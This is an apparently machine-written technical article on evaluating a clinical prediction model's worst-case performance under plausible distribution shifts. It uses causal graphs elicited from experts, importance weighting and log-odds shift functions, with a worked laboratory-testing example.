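# Testing a predictive model against the worst plausible change in its data

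## What a worst-case shift evaluation measures

A worst-case shift evaluation estimates how badly an existing predictive model could perform if conditions changed in ways that experts consider plausible. The evaluator uses data they already have and runs the evaluation before the model is used under the new conditions. In ordinary testing, developers usually set aside part of their data, fit the model on the rest and count its errors on the part they set aside. Both parts come from the same source, so the error count is a reliable guide only to places and times that resemble that source.

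A model that diagnoses a disease from one hospital's electronic records can fail at a second hospital where only the testing policy differs. Doctors at the first hospital order a certain laboratory test mainly for patients they already suspect of having the disease, so the order itself is evidence of illness, whatever the result. A model fitted to these records will use the order to predict the disease. The second hospital runs the test on every patient at admission, so the order no longer carries any information, but the model still counts it as a sign of disease and flags many healthy people as sick. Counting the model's errors on the first hospital's data would not have revealed this problem.

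In real records, test orders carry a lot of information. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and examined how well 272 common laboratory tests predicted survival over three years. For 233 of the tests, the presence of an order, regardless of its result, was significantly associated with survival. In 118 of 174 tests, the timing of the order predicted survival more accurately than the result did. A model can legitimately use such signals. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database*, a review of prediction models for children in intensive care, recommends telling the model which results are missing, because this typically improves its predictions. The same review warns that performance can then reflect ordering behaviour as much as physiology. None of the ten studies it covers trained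 on earlier years and tested on later ones, which would at least have exposed the models to changes in practice.

The performance of predictive models changes by widely varying amounts when they are used at new hospitals. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, a meta-analysis of 84 studies, compared performance on the developers' own data with performance at new hospitals. It measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome above one who did not. On average AUROC fell by only 0.037, but individual changes ranged from a loss of 0.391 to a gain of 0.140, a far wider spread than chance would explain. The studies covered very different outcomes and patient populations, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of testing policy or any other single cause. They do suggest that the average change in past moves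 is a poor guide to the change at the next hospital.

### Loss, shifts and the robustness set

A loss is a number that scores how wrong one prediction is. The simplest, 0–1 loss, is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so its average over many patients is the error rate. The average loss depends on both the model and the probability distribution of the cases, meaning how often each combination of features and disease status occurs. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution that produced the available data and the distribution of cases the model is used on.

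Papers differ on what counts as dataset shift. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for a mismatch between development and deployment data that makes a system underperform. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* counts any difference in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. The broader meaning suits evaluation better because the evaluator does not know in advance whether a shift will raise a model's loss, lower it or leave it unchanged.

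Most mathematically possible shifts are of no interest, since nothing in the world would bring them about. A causal graph helps to describe the ones that something might bring about. It is a diagram without cycles whose arrows run from causes to effects, and it splits the joint distribution into mechanisms. A mechanism is the process that sets one variable given its direct causes. Let Y stand for disease (1 for sick, 0 for healthy), O for the test order (1 if a doctor orders the test) and L for the result. Disease affects whether doctors order the test, disease also affects the result, and there is no result without an order. The arrows therefore run from Y to O, from Y to L and from O to L, and the distribution factors as

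P(Y, O, L) = P(Y) · P(O | Y) · P(L | O, Y).

A new testing policy changes P(O | Y) but not P(Y) or P(L | O, Y). It also changes the proportion of tested patients who are sick. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, note that this rules out a common simplification in robustness research, which allows the distribution of the features X to change but assumes that P(Y | X) does not.

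The robustness set, written 𝒫, is the set of shifted distributions that the evaluator accepts as plausible, usually after asking domain experts which mechanisms could change and by how much. For a fixed model f that predicts Y from X, with loss ℓ, the worst-case loss is

sup over P in 𝒫 of E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y)].

Here E_P denotes the average under the distribution P, and "sup" is the supremum, the smallest number that none of these averages exceeds. If the set contains a worst distribution, the supremum is the model's average loss under it. Thams and colleagues want a readable description of that distribution as well as the supremum. A low worst-case loss can build confidence in the model before deployment. If the loss is high, the description shows where the model is weak.

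The worst-case loss can only be interpreted together with the set 𝒫. Adding distributions to 𝒫 can never lower the loss, so a low figure may only mean that the set is too narrow, and a high one that it includes implausible distributions. If the evaluator places no limit on testing policy, the worst case in the example is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. The worst-case loss is also not a forecast, because the formula assigns no probabilities to the members of 𝒫, and the distribution that produces the maximum may never occur where the model is used.

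### Importance weighting and its limits

The evaluator has data from one distribution and needs to estimate average losses under others. Importance weighting does this by weighting each case by the ratio of its probability under the new distribution to its probability under the old one. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, describe it as a fundamental procedure in statistics and machine learning.

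Suppose a hospital's test data contain 80 patients under 65 and 20 patients aged 65 or over. The model errs on 8 of the younger patients (10%) and on 6 of the older ones (30%), which makes 14 errors in 100. What error rate should a hospital expect if its patients divide equally between the two age groups? Each younger patient receives a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each older patient a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted errors add up to 8 × 0.625 + 6 × 2.5 = 20, so the estimate is 20%. In general, with P₀ for the distribution behind the available data and w = P/P₀ for the weight,

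E_P[ℓ] = E_P₀[w · ℓ].

The calculation assumes that the model's error rate within each age group is the same at both hospitals. If older patients at the second hospital are frailer than patients of the same age at the first, the weights will not account for the difference.

Reweighting also needs the old data to contain every kind of case that the new distribution can produce. The set of cases that can occur under a distribution is called its support. If the second hospital also treats children and the first never did, calculating the weight for a child would require dividing by zero, and no reweighting of adults gives evidence about children. The old data may include kinds of patients whom the new hospital never sees, because those patients receive a weight of zero. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) finds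 that standard importance weighting is adequate when the training support matches or covers the test support. The paper's extension to other cases relies on validation data from outside the training support, which an evaluator working only with the original data does not have.

*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) gives a clinical example of the same limit. Data from an emergency department cannot reliably show how a model will perform in an intensive care unit, because some events in intensive care cannot occur in the emergency department, and an evaluator can only change how often events appear in the data, not add new ones.

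The estimate becomes unreliable when the sample has few examples of a group, well before it has none. With only 2 older patients in the sample of 100, each would carry a weight of 25, and one error on either would add 25 percentage points to the estimate. Evaluators also rarely know both distributions and have to estimate the ratio, which *Mandoline* (2021) identifies as a particular challenge for high-dimensional data. The causal graph simplifies this when only P(O | Y) changes, because P(Y) and P(L | O, Y) appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the weight and cancel. The evaluator then needs only the new and old probabilities of ordering a test.

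### The laboratory-testing example

Thams and colleagues also give a version of the testing problem small enough to check by hand. Half of all patients are sick. Doctors order the test for 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick patients, so half of all patients undergo it. Results follow a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on −0.5 for the healthy and 0.5 for the sick. Untested patients have a placeholder result of 0. The model uses only whether the test was ordered (O) and its result (L). It predicts disease in untested patients from the observed frequency of disease among them, and in tested patients by logistic regression on the result.

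With plenty of training data, Bayes' theorem gives the rule at which this model arrives. Among untested patients, 27% are sick, so the model predicts "healthy" for all of them. Among tested patients, before anyone looks at the result, the odds of disease are 0.73 to 0.27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of these odds is 1. A result L then adds the logarithm of the ratio between the two normal densities:

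½(L + 0.5)² − ½(L − 0.5)² = L.

The log-odds of disease for a tested patient are therefore 1 + L, so the model predicts "sick" whenever L exceeds −1. If the order carried no information, the cut-off would be one standard deviation higher, at 0, halfway between the two means.

Tested healthy patients have results centred on −0.5, half a standard deviation above the cut-off, so the model wrongly predicts "sick" for 69% of them. Results for tested sick patients are centred one and a half standard deviations above the cut-off, so the model misses only 7% of them.

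| Group | Share of patients | Error rate | Contribution to overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untested, healthy | 0.365 | 0 | 0 |
| Untested, sick | 0.135 | 1 | 0.135 |
| Tested, healthy | 0.135 | 0.69 | 0.093 |
| Tested, sick | 0.365 | 0.07 | 0.026 |

The contributions add up to an error rate of about 25%, which matches the 75% accuracy that Thams and colleagues report. More than half of the error comes from untested sick patients.

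A change in testing policy alters the shares but not the error rates, provided that the new policy picks patients by disease status or at random. (If doctors chose patients by symptoms that also went with higher or lower results, the tested healthy would become a different sort of group, and 0.69 would no longer apply.) Write q₀ for the proportion of healthy patients who undergo the test and q₁ for the proportion of sick patients. The overall error rate is then

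½ · [0.69 q₀ + (1 − q₁) + 0.07 q₁].

At the hospital that tests everyone on admission, q₀ and q₁ both equal 1 and the error rate rises to 38%. Importance weighting gives the same error rate from the original data by weighting tested healthy patients by 1/0.27, tested sick patients by 1/0.73, and untested patients by 0. The model performs worse even though it now receives a result for every patient. A model with its cut-off at 0 would err on 31% of the same patients.

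### How evaluation differs from training and monitoring

Much of the research on distribution shift tries to produce better models. Distributionally robust optimisation, for example, searches for the model with the lowest worst-case loss over a set of distributions. An evaluator takes the model as given, like the third-party reviewer described by Subbaswamy and colleagues. The method of Thams and colleagues requires only a record of the model's losses, not access to the model itself. Robust training can also greatly reduce accuracy. In the laboratory example, a model that ignored both orders and results would be unaffected by any change in testing policy, but it would have no other information to use and would be wrong about half of all patients everywhere. The existing model does better than that both at its original hospital and under universal testing. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in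 *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, add that retraining may be expensive, or impossible where data are scarce, as with rare diseases. An evaluation can still help to decide where an existing model is fit for use.

Monitoring begins once a model is in service. Finlayson and colleagues report that the University of Michigan Hospital switched off its sepsis-alert model in April 2020, after changes in its patients during the COVID-19 pandemic led to spurious alerts. Problems can be harder to spot than this, because the correct labels often arrive late or never. Teams therefore tend to track shifts in the incoming data, but *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that detecting a shift does not show how it affects the model. Its method reproduces the observed shift on baseline data with known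 labels and measures the model's performance there. A worst-case evaluation similarly measures performance under a shift, but one that has not yet happened. It can therefore inform the decision to deploy, but the evaluator must choose which shifts to try without incoming data as a guide.

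## Asking experts which parts of the data-generating process can change

Without data from the new hospital, an evaluator has to ask experts how such data are generated. The evaluator lists the variables and draws a causal graph to factorise the joint distribution into mechanisms. For each mechanism, the evaluator asks who or what sets it and whether that differs between sites or over time, then marks it as fixed or changeable.

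### Drawing the graph with experts

Rodrigues, Kreif and colleagues (2022), in *Reflection on modern methods*, describe a workshop on online consultations in English general practice. In two and a half hours, 20 patients, health professionals, researchers, health-service commissioners and industry representatives worked out causal graphs. The organisers wanted to estimate the effect of an intervention, but most of their advice also applies to testing a predictive model. They recommend listing variables whether or not the database contains them, and making each one specific and measurable ("years of schooling" instead of "education"). The variables should then usually be ordered by time, since a later event can't cause an earlier one.

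Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because an arrow allows a direct effect of any size, while a missing arrow rules the effect out. Rodrigues and colleagues therefore advise facilitators to start with all variables connected, ask which arrows the experts would remove, and ask how confident they are that the two variables have no causal relation. *Bayesian belief network modelling of household food security in rural South Africa* describes a similar routine, in which researchers took local experts through the variables in causal order and asked which earlier variables affected each one. Arrows drawn this way run from earlier to later variables, so they cannot form a cycle.

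The consultation workshop ran short of time for this step. Participants new to causal graphs found them hard to draw, so the facilitators drew while the participants talked, and the researchers added missing arrows afterwards. Emailed requests for corrections got few replies. For the graph on hospital use, the experts still added the patient's level of English and digital literacy, two common causes of online consultation and hospital use that the researchers' literature search had not found. Seven other common causes came from both the experts and the literature, and six, such as waiting times and the clinician's experience, came only from the literature.

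No single expert has to know the whole graph, because each mechanism describes one process and, as *Causal Modeling* (2013) points out, different experts can each describe the process they know. For *Urinary tract infections in children*, researchers consulted specialists in emergency medicine, microbiology, nephrology and laboratory science, among others. Many of the arrows were uncontroversial because they linked visible events that happened in a clear order. In the supplement to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues advise hospitals to set up a governance committee with expertise in both the AI system and its clinical use. Such a committee is an obvious place to start looking for experts.

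### Asking what sets each mechanism

In its fuller version, the laboratory example of Thams and colleagues also includes the patient's age, A. Suppose the experts keep the earlier arrows and agree that age affects both the risk of disease and the decision to order a test. The distribution then factors as

P(A, Y, O, L) = P(A) · P(Y | A) · P(O | A, Y) · P(L | O, Y).

Each factor leads to a question that a clinician or a laboratory manager could answer. The answers below are invented for a model about to move to a second hospital in the same city.

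| Mechanism | Question | Answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Who comes to the second hospital, and are they older or younger? | Both hospitals serve the same districts. | Fixed |
| Disease, given age | Among patients of the same age, is the disease more or less common there? | About as common; neither hospital takes special referrals. | Fixed |
| Test order, given age and disease | Who decides to order the test, and is there a protocol? | Each emergency department writes its own protocol and revises it every few years. | Changeable |
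| Result, given order and disease | What else affects the result: the analyser, the units, the handling of samples? | One laboratory processes the samples from both hospitals. | Fixed |

With these marks, the robustness set contains distributions of the form

P(A) · P(Y | A) · Q(O | A, Y) · P(L | O, Y),

where Q is a testing policy that may differ from the present one, within limits that the evaluator has yet to set. If the second hospital had its own laboratory, P(L | O, Y) would be changeable as well, and the method of Thams and colleagues allows both mechanisms to change at once.

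It is more useful to ask experts which person, document or machine sets a mechanism than to ask whether the mechanism could conceivably change, since the answer to the second question is nearly always yes. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2022), in *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms*, discuss a model that diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays very accurately at the medical centre where researchers developed it but much less accurately at similar centres. The model had learned to use the text, orientation and colouring of the images, which depended on the equipment, hospital policy and technicians' preferences. A technician asked who chooses the image settings would probably mention these factors, which a lung specialist asked about pneumonia would have little reason to bring up.

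Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria define a mechanism shift as an arbitrary change in the distribution of a variable given its direct causes. They record it on the graph by marking every arrow into that variable as unstable. An evaluator can also mark a single arrow to describe a narrower change, such as doctors giving age more weight when they order tests while responding to signs of disease as before.

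### Immutable, mutable and dependent variables

In their 2021 evaluation framework, Subbaswamy and colleagues turn such marks into a division of the variables into three groups. The immutable variables, Z, keep their distribution. The distribution of the mutable variables, W, may change given the immutable ones. All remaining variables, V, are dependent: they respond to the other two groups in the same way as before. Any such division gives a factorisation,

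P(V, W, Z) = P(V | W, Z) · P(W | Z) · P(Z),

and the evaluation replaces only P(W | Z), with a new distribution Q(W | Z). In the laboratory example, age and disease are immutable, the test order is mutable and the result is dependent. The overall distribution of results will still change if more patients undergo the test. Only the distribution of results among patients with the same age, disease status and test order stays as it was.

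An evaluator who makes all the features mutable and leaves the immutable group empty is making the common simplifying assumption that only P(X) changes. To show how this affects a question about testing policy, Subbaswamy and colleagues searched for the 60% of the evaluation data on which a real diagnostic model performed worst. When the distribution of all the features could change, the patients in this subset had substantially different ages from those in the full data. When only test ordering could change, the age distribution stayed the same.

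The unchanged ages are expected, because the method forces immutable variables to keep their distribution. The distorted ages are more informative, because they show that a search over all features can measure the model's performance on a different population of patients when the evaluator wanted to measure it under a different way of ordering tests.

### When a shift describes a change of policy

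The arithmetic works for any division of the variables, but not every division describes something a hospital could do. Thams and colleagues give a counterexample, in which the evaluator factors the distribution as

P(Y) · P(O | Y) · P(L, A | O, Y).

This correctly describes the original data. But if P(O | Y) changes while the other factors stay fixed, the distribution of patients' ages changes too, and a testing policy cannot affect how old patients are.

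For illustration, take 200 healthy patients, 100 of whom are 65 or over. Doctors test 45 of the older patients and 9 of the younger ones. They therefore test 27% of the healthy patients, as in the original example, and 83% of those tested are older. Suppose the model moves to the hospital that tests everyone. The factorisation above gives every tested healthy patient a weight of 1/0.27, or about 3.7. The 45 older patients then represent 167 people and the 9 younger ones represent 33, so 83% of the healthy patients at the new hospital appear to be 65 or over. The causal factorisation uses P(O | A, Y), which gives tested older patients a weight of 1/0.45 and tested younger patients a weight of 1/0.09. Each age group then represents 100 people, the correct number.

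In the original example, this mistake would not affect the estimated error rate, because the model ignores age and the results depend only on disease. But suppose another model errs on 80% of the older and 40% of the younger healthy patients who undergo the test. Its estimated error rate among healthy patients under universal testing would be 73% with weights that ignore age and 60% with weights that account for it.

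The mistake is to treat age as a dependent variable when doctors use it to decide whom to test. Subbaswamy and colleagues state that, in general, a shift in P(W | Z) describes a change of policy if the immutable variables are enough to adjust for confounding between W and the variables it affects. Confounding here means that something influences both W and those variables, so part of their association is not an effect of W.

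Changing P(W | Z) is provably equivalent to changing the policy that determines W when W is the only mutable variable, the data contain every common cause, and Z contains every variable that W does not affect, directly or indirectly. A new policy replaces the rule that produces W from its direct causes. Once those causes are known, the other variables in Z carry no further information about W, so P(W | Z) is the same as the distribution of W given its direct causes. Z can include variables beyond the direct causes if they come before W in the causal order, but it must exclude variables that W affects. If the evaluator made test results immutable, for example, the number of tests could not change, because every untested patient has the same placeholder result.

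A clinician may object that nobody knows who is sick when the test is ordered. The arrow from disease to order stands for the symptoms and suspicions that lie between them, and omitting these can introduce error. Suppose doctors order the test mainly for patients with a fever, and fever is associated with higher results in both healthy and sick patients. The tested patients then have higher results than the untested patients would have had, so testing everyone would add lower results to the data. If fever is among the immutable variables, the weights account for this. If nobody recorded fever, reweighting by age and disease will not correct the error, and the evaluator will have to bound its effect by other means.

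### Adding a dependence that the original data lack

A new policy may respond to something that the present one ignores. Suppose now that doctors at the original hospital take no account of age when they order the test, but the experts expect a guideline that recommends it for everyone aged 65 or over. The original graph then has no arrow from age to test order. Thams and colleagues show that the evaluator may add one. In the original data, age carries no information about the order once disease status is known, so

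P(O | Y) = P(O | A, Y),

and the evaluator can use either side of the equation in the factorisation. With P(O | A, Y) in place, the new policy Q(O | A, Y) can vary with age. The added arrow has no effect in the original data and matters only under the shift.

The new arrow must not create a cycle. The evaluator cannot add an arrow from the test result to the test order, for example, because the order already affects the result. If the experts expect a policy under which an abnormal result leads to a second test, the evaluator needs separate variables for the first and second orders. Removing a dependence does not require changing the graph. Universal testing, for instance, gives every patient the same probability of a test, whatever their age or disease status.

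### How far experts agree

Even a clear verbal explanation can lead to more than one causal graph. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) reports on research in which two assistants independently turned the same explanations into causal graphs. When one assistant drew a link between two factors, there was a 77% chance that the other did too, but they drew exactly the same graph only 51% of the time. An evaluator who draws a graph from interview notes should therefore check each arrow with the experts.

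Experts can also be wrong or not know. According to *DoWhy* (2021), some confuse correlation with causation, and some do not understand the system well enough to describe it. Others cannot name individual arrows but can state constraints on the graph, for instance that a test result cannot affect a patient's age. A group of experts can also agree without having first-hand knowledge. Many of the clinicians consulted for *Modeling COVID-19 disease processes by remote elicitation of causal Bayesian networks* worked in Australia, which had few cases at the time, so they had little direct experience of treating the disease. The graphs captured their theoretical understanding of it.

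Disagreements are easier to see if groups work separately before they meet. *Building causal models in pain research* describes making one graph from published studies, one with a group of specialists and one with people who live with chronic pain, and only then combining them. With more experts and variables, an evaluator can ask each expert about some pairs of variables and look for the graph that best fits all the answers. *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) surveys ways of doing this.

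### Graphs drafted by language models

Several research groups have tried to save experts' time by having language models produce the first draft. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) tests a language model on benchmark networks whose arrows are already known. On average, the model was right 93.3% of the time about which way an arrow runs, but only 66.4% of the time about whether an arrow exists. On two of the networks, its accuracy on the second question was 52.2% and 43.9%. Some of the errors are easy to understand. For example, one network has no causal relation between a kinked breathing tube and a pulmonary shunt, although a kinked tube could plausibly contribute to a shunt by affecting ventilation.

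Language models tend to draw too many arrows in causal graphs. In *InsightFlow* (2026), a model and two human annotators drew graphs from 46 mental-health sessions. The model's graphs contained 29% of the possible links, compared with 25% for the human graphs. They also averaged 1.06 triangles of linked variables, compared with 0.40 and 0.14 for the two annotators. Experts generally found the extra links plausible, and the annotators agreed only modestly with each other, so it is hard to say how many of those links were mistakes. *Causal Modeling of Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes via Adaptive LLM Proposals* (2026) tested graphs against an expert-built obstetrics network and a synthetic benchmark. Graphs from language models included more of the true dependencies than graphs learned from data alone, but also more false ones. The paper argues that in medicine it is worse to overlook a dependence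 than to assume one that does not exist.

For a worst-case evaluation, that argument holds only for some arrows. An unnecessary arrow into the test order from something that precedes it, such as the patient's occupation, gives the evaluator one more variable to adjust for and makes the estimate less precise. A missing arrow can bias the estimate, as in the age example above. A reversed arrow is also harmful, because it can put a consequence of the test among the immutable variables. A draft with too many arrows is therefore a reasonable starting point for clinicians, who can remove the arrows they don't believe and check the directions of the rest against the order of events. But the accuracy figures measure only how well models draw arrows, not how well they judge which mechanisms differ between two particular hospitals. Those differences may depend on a local protocol that has never been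 published.

Language models can also draft more graphs than any group of experts could. *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings* (2026) describes a method for hospital quality improvement that needs a separate graph for each patient, based on the patient's chart. A language model reasons about the clinical course before it chooses variables and arrows, and later steps handle formatting and checking. A worst-case evaluation usually needs only one graph, or a few rival ones, so experts can realistically check every arrow that matters.

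### Running rival graphs

Many disagreements between experts have no effect on the evaluation. If only test ordering can change, the weights depend on P(O | A, Y) and its replacement. Experts may disagree about whether age affects the risk of disease directly or through some other recorded condition, but the weights are the same either way, as long as the test order affects neither the disease nor the condition. The experts can therefore concentrate on the causes and effects of the variables that can change.

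When experts disagree about whether an earlier variable influences the test order, the evaluator can usually include it, with some loss of precision. The data may also settle the question. A graph without an arrow from age to test order implies that healthy patients of all ages are equally likely to undergo the test, and the rates of 45% and 9% in the illustration above would contradict that. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (2023) offers a formal test for whole graphs and tries it on simulated experts who know the arrows for only part of the system.

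Some disputes remain because different graphs fit the data equally well. Suppose the records contain a diagnosis code. One expert believes that triage nurses enter it before the doctor decides on the test, and another believes that clerks enter it after the result arrives. If nurses enter it first, the code may influence whether the doctor orders the test and should be immutable. If clerks enter it afterward, it is dependent. If nobody can find out which expert is right, the evaluator should compute the worst-case loss under both assumptions.

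Padh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It*, make this systematic for estimates of causal effects. They sort possible arrows into certainly present, certainly absent and in doubt. They estimate the effect under the acyclic graphs that fit this sorting and report the lowest and highest values. In their example with four variables, only five graphs remain, few enough to try one by one. The number of graphs grows extremely fast as more arrows are in doubt, so for larger problems they search for the two extremes by numerical optimisation. Their method assumes that the data include all the relevant variables.

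Analysts can apply the same procedure to the worst-case loss and, to be cautious, report the highest value along with the graph that produced it. If the loss is acceptable under every graph, the experts need not resolve their disagreement. If it is acceptable under only some graphs, the arrows that differ between the acceptable and unacceptable graphs deserve more of the experts' time.

Rival graphs are worth trying even when all the experts agree, since the experts may share a mistake. *DAG With Omitted Objects Displayed (DAGWOOD)* (2020) gives a method for listing the alternatives to an agreed graph. For a simple graph with an exposure, an outcome and one common cause, the method produces five. Two add another common cause, known or unknown, and one has the outcome cause the exposure. In the other two, the supposed common cause is instead an intermediate step between exposure and outcome,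 or an effect of both. The analyst has to justify dismissing each alternative as negligible or impossible. An algorithm can also supply an alternative. *Lung Cancer Detection Using Bayesian Networks* used a graph agreed by three clinicians alongside one that an algorithm had learned from the data.

Sometimes there is no defensible causal graph. *CausalShift* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, grades the available causal knowledge on four levels, from a full graph down to a single dataset with many variables, and uses purely statistical methods at the lowest level. Thams and colleagues note that their calculations still work for a factorisation with no causal meaning. Without a causal graph, the evaluator can still report how sensitive the model is to a change in the chosen conditional distribution, but should not present the worst case as a possible result of a hospital changing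 its policy.

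## Setting the form and size of a plausible change

When experts agree that the second hospital may order tests differently, the evaluator knows which factor of the distribution to replace, but its replacement, the new policy Q(O | A, Y), could be almost anything. Thams and colleagues narrow the choice by starting from the present policy and adding a change that depends on a few numbers, the shift parameter δ. The evaluator must choose the form of the change and then set limits on δ.

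### Natural parameters

Log-odds, used earlier for the probability of disease, can also describe the probability p that a patient undergoes the test. They are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is 0 at 50%, negative below it and positive above it. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts log-odds back into a probability, so one can write any testing policy as

P(O = 1 | A, Y) = σ(η(A, Y)),

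where η(A, Y) is the log-odds of a test for a patient of age A and disease status Y. The small laboratory example leaves out age and has η(Y) = −1 + 2Y. Healthy patients have log-odds of −1, which is a probability of 27%, and sick patients have log-odds of 1, which is 73%.

Log-odds are the natural parameter of a binary variable. Many other distributions also have natural parameters. A conditional exponential family is a mechanism of the form

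P(W | Z) = g(W) · exp(η(Z)ᵀ T(W) − h(η(Z))).

Here T(W) contains the features of W whose probabilities vary with Z, g(W) is a factor that does not involve Z, and h makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the test order, T(O) = O, g(O) = 1 and h(η) = log(1 + e^η). The probability that O = 1 is then e^η/(1 + e^η), which equals σ(η), and the probability that O = 0 is 1/(1 + e^η). The same form covers categorical variables, normal and gamma distributions, and Poisson counts, for which η is the logarithm of the expected count.

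A shift replaces η(Z) with

η(Z) + s(Z; δ),

where the shift function s is zero for every Z when δ = 0. The present policy can be as complicated as the data require, because η can be any function of age and disease. Only the change needs a simple form, and the change is the part that experts have to discuss.

### Three shift functions for test ordering

The simplest shift function, s = δ, adds the same amount to every patient's log-odds of being tested. It could describe a hospital with a larger or smaller budget for tests. With δ = 1, the testing rate rises from 27% to 50% among healthy patients and from 73% to 88% among sick patients. The percentage-point changes differ, but the shift multiplies every patient's odds of being tested by the same factor, e^δ.

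If doctors at the second hospital might be better or worse at picking out sick patients, the evaluator needs separate changes for the two groups:

s(Y; δ) = δ_H · (1 − Y) + δ_S · Y.

This function can produce any pair of testing rates strictly between 0 and 100%. An equivalent version is s = δ₀ + δ₁Y, where δ₀ is the change for all patients and δ₁ is the extra change for sick patients. Both versions describe the same policies, but the same limits on their parameters allow different changes. If δ_H and δ_S can both range from −1 to 1, testing can rise to 50% among the healthy and fall to 50% among the sick, and a test order then carries no information about disease. If δ₀ and δ₁ have those limits instead, the gap between the two groups' log-odds can narrow only from 2 to 1.

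A shift function can also depend on age. For a guideline that affects only patients aged 65 or over, s equals δ for those patients and 0 for everyone else. In the earlier illustration, doctors tested 45% of older healthy patients and 9% of younger ones. With δ = 1, the older group's rate rises to 69% and the younger group's stays at 9%. For a shift that varies gradually with age, the evaluator could use s = δ · (A − 65)/10, which adds δ for every decade above 65 and subtracts δ for every decade below.

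The most flexible option gives every combination of causes its own parameter. With k binary causes, this means 2^k parameters, and someone has to justify a limit for each. A single parameter can sometimes capture a change that would otherwise need several. For instance, the function s = δ · η(Z) strengthens the existing pattern of testing when δ is positive and weakens it when δ is between −1 and 0. At δ = −1, every patient has a 50% chance of being tested. In the laboratory example, the overall testing rate stays at half but the model's error rate rises from 25% to 44%, so the overall testing rate is not enough to describe a policy.

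### Why log-odds

Log-odds can be a better scale than percentages for defining changes, even though clinicians think in percentages. Thams and colleagues give an example with two independent events, whose probabilities are 0.0001 and 0.6. Adding 0.1 to both makes the first event about a thousand times as common but raises the second probability only modestly, to 0.7. In log-odds, the two changes are 7.0 and 0.44, which better matches intuition about their sizes. Adding 0.44 to the log-odds of the rare event would only raise its probability to about 0.00016. Log-odds are also unbounded, so a shift can never produce a probability below 0 or above 1.

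A common scale is most useful when several mechanisms can change at once and one limit has to cover them all. However, equal shifts on that scale are not necessarily equally plausible. For example, a practice that each department sets for itself may vary much more between hospitals than a protocol prescribed by national law.

### Turning a testing rate into δ

Experts can still state limits as rates. For the uniform shift s = δ, Thams and colleagues prove that the overall testing rate always increases with δ (Proposition B.1), so each achievable rate corresponds to exactly one δ. The evaluator can find that δ by binary search, which tries the midpoint of an interval, checks whether the resulting rate is too high or too low, and repeats on the half that contains the answer.

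Suppose the experts say that the overall testing rate, now 50%, could fall to 30%. In the laboratory example, the overall rate is ½ · [σ(−1 + δ) + σ(1 + δ)]. This rate is above 30% at δ = 0 and below 30% at δ = −2, so the search for the δ that gives 30% starts halfway between them, at δ = −1.

| δ | Healthy patients tested | Sick patients tested | Overall rate | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 11.9% | 50.0% | 31.0% | Lower |
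| −1.5 | 7.6% | 37.8% | 22.7% | Higher |
| −1.25 | 9.5% | 43.8% | 26.7% | Higher |
| −1.125 | 10.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | Higher |
| −1.0625 | 11.3% | 48.4% | 29.9% | Higher |

A few more steps give δ = −1.05, at which doctors test 11% of healthy patients and 49% of sick patients, or 30% overall.

Asking for the new rate is safer than asking for a percentage change, which can be ambiguous. "Testing could fall by 20%" might mean a fall of 20 percentage points, to 30%, or a fall of one-fifth, to 40%. The second reading corresponds to δ = −0.51 and an error rate of 27%, compared with 31% for the first.

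A finite δ cannot produce every overall testing rate. If a protocol requires the test for 10% of patients and forbids it for 5%, those patients' log-odds of being tested are infinite, so adding δ does not change them and the overall rate must stay between 10% and 95%. If the experts think the protocol itself could change, the evaluator has to model that change separately. The data also contain no tested cases to reweight for patients whom doctors currently never test.

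### Continuous variables

Test results are continuous, so a change of laboratory needs a different shift function. A plain mean shift adds δ to the mean μ(Z) in every group. This suits a badly calibrated analyser that adds the same amount to each result. The shift can be unrealistic when the groups have very different spreads. Thams and colleagues consider a variable with mean 0 in two groups and variance 1 in the first and 0.001 in the second. Raising both means by 1 moves the first group by one standard deviation and the second by about 32.

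A variance-scaled mean shift moves the mean to μ(Z) + δσ²(Z), where σ²(Z) is the variance of the group. With δ = 1, the two means in the example rise by 1 and 0.001. A normal distribution has two natural parameters, μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²), and adding δ to the first produces this shift. The scaling overcorrects if the aim is to move every group by the same number of standard deviations, because the first group moves by 1 standard deviation and the second by 0.03. The evaluator can then use μ(Z) + δσ(Z) instead. In the laboratory example the results have variance 1 in both groups, so all three shifts are the same. Each would apply only to tested patients, since the placeholder for a missing result doesn't depend on the analyser.

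A change in spread needs more care because a variance can't be negative. Multiplying both natural parameters by 1 + δ, with δ greater than −1, leaves the mean unchanged and changes the variance to σ²/(1 + δ).

### Three rounds with experts

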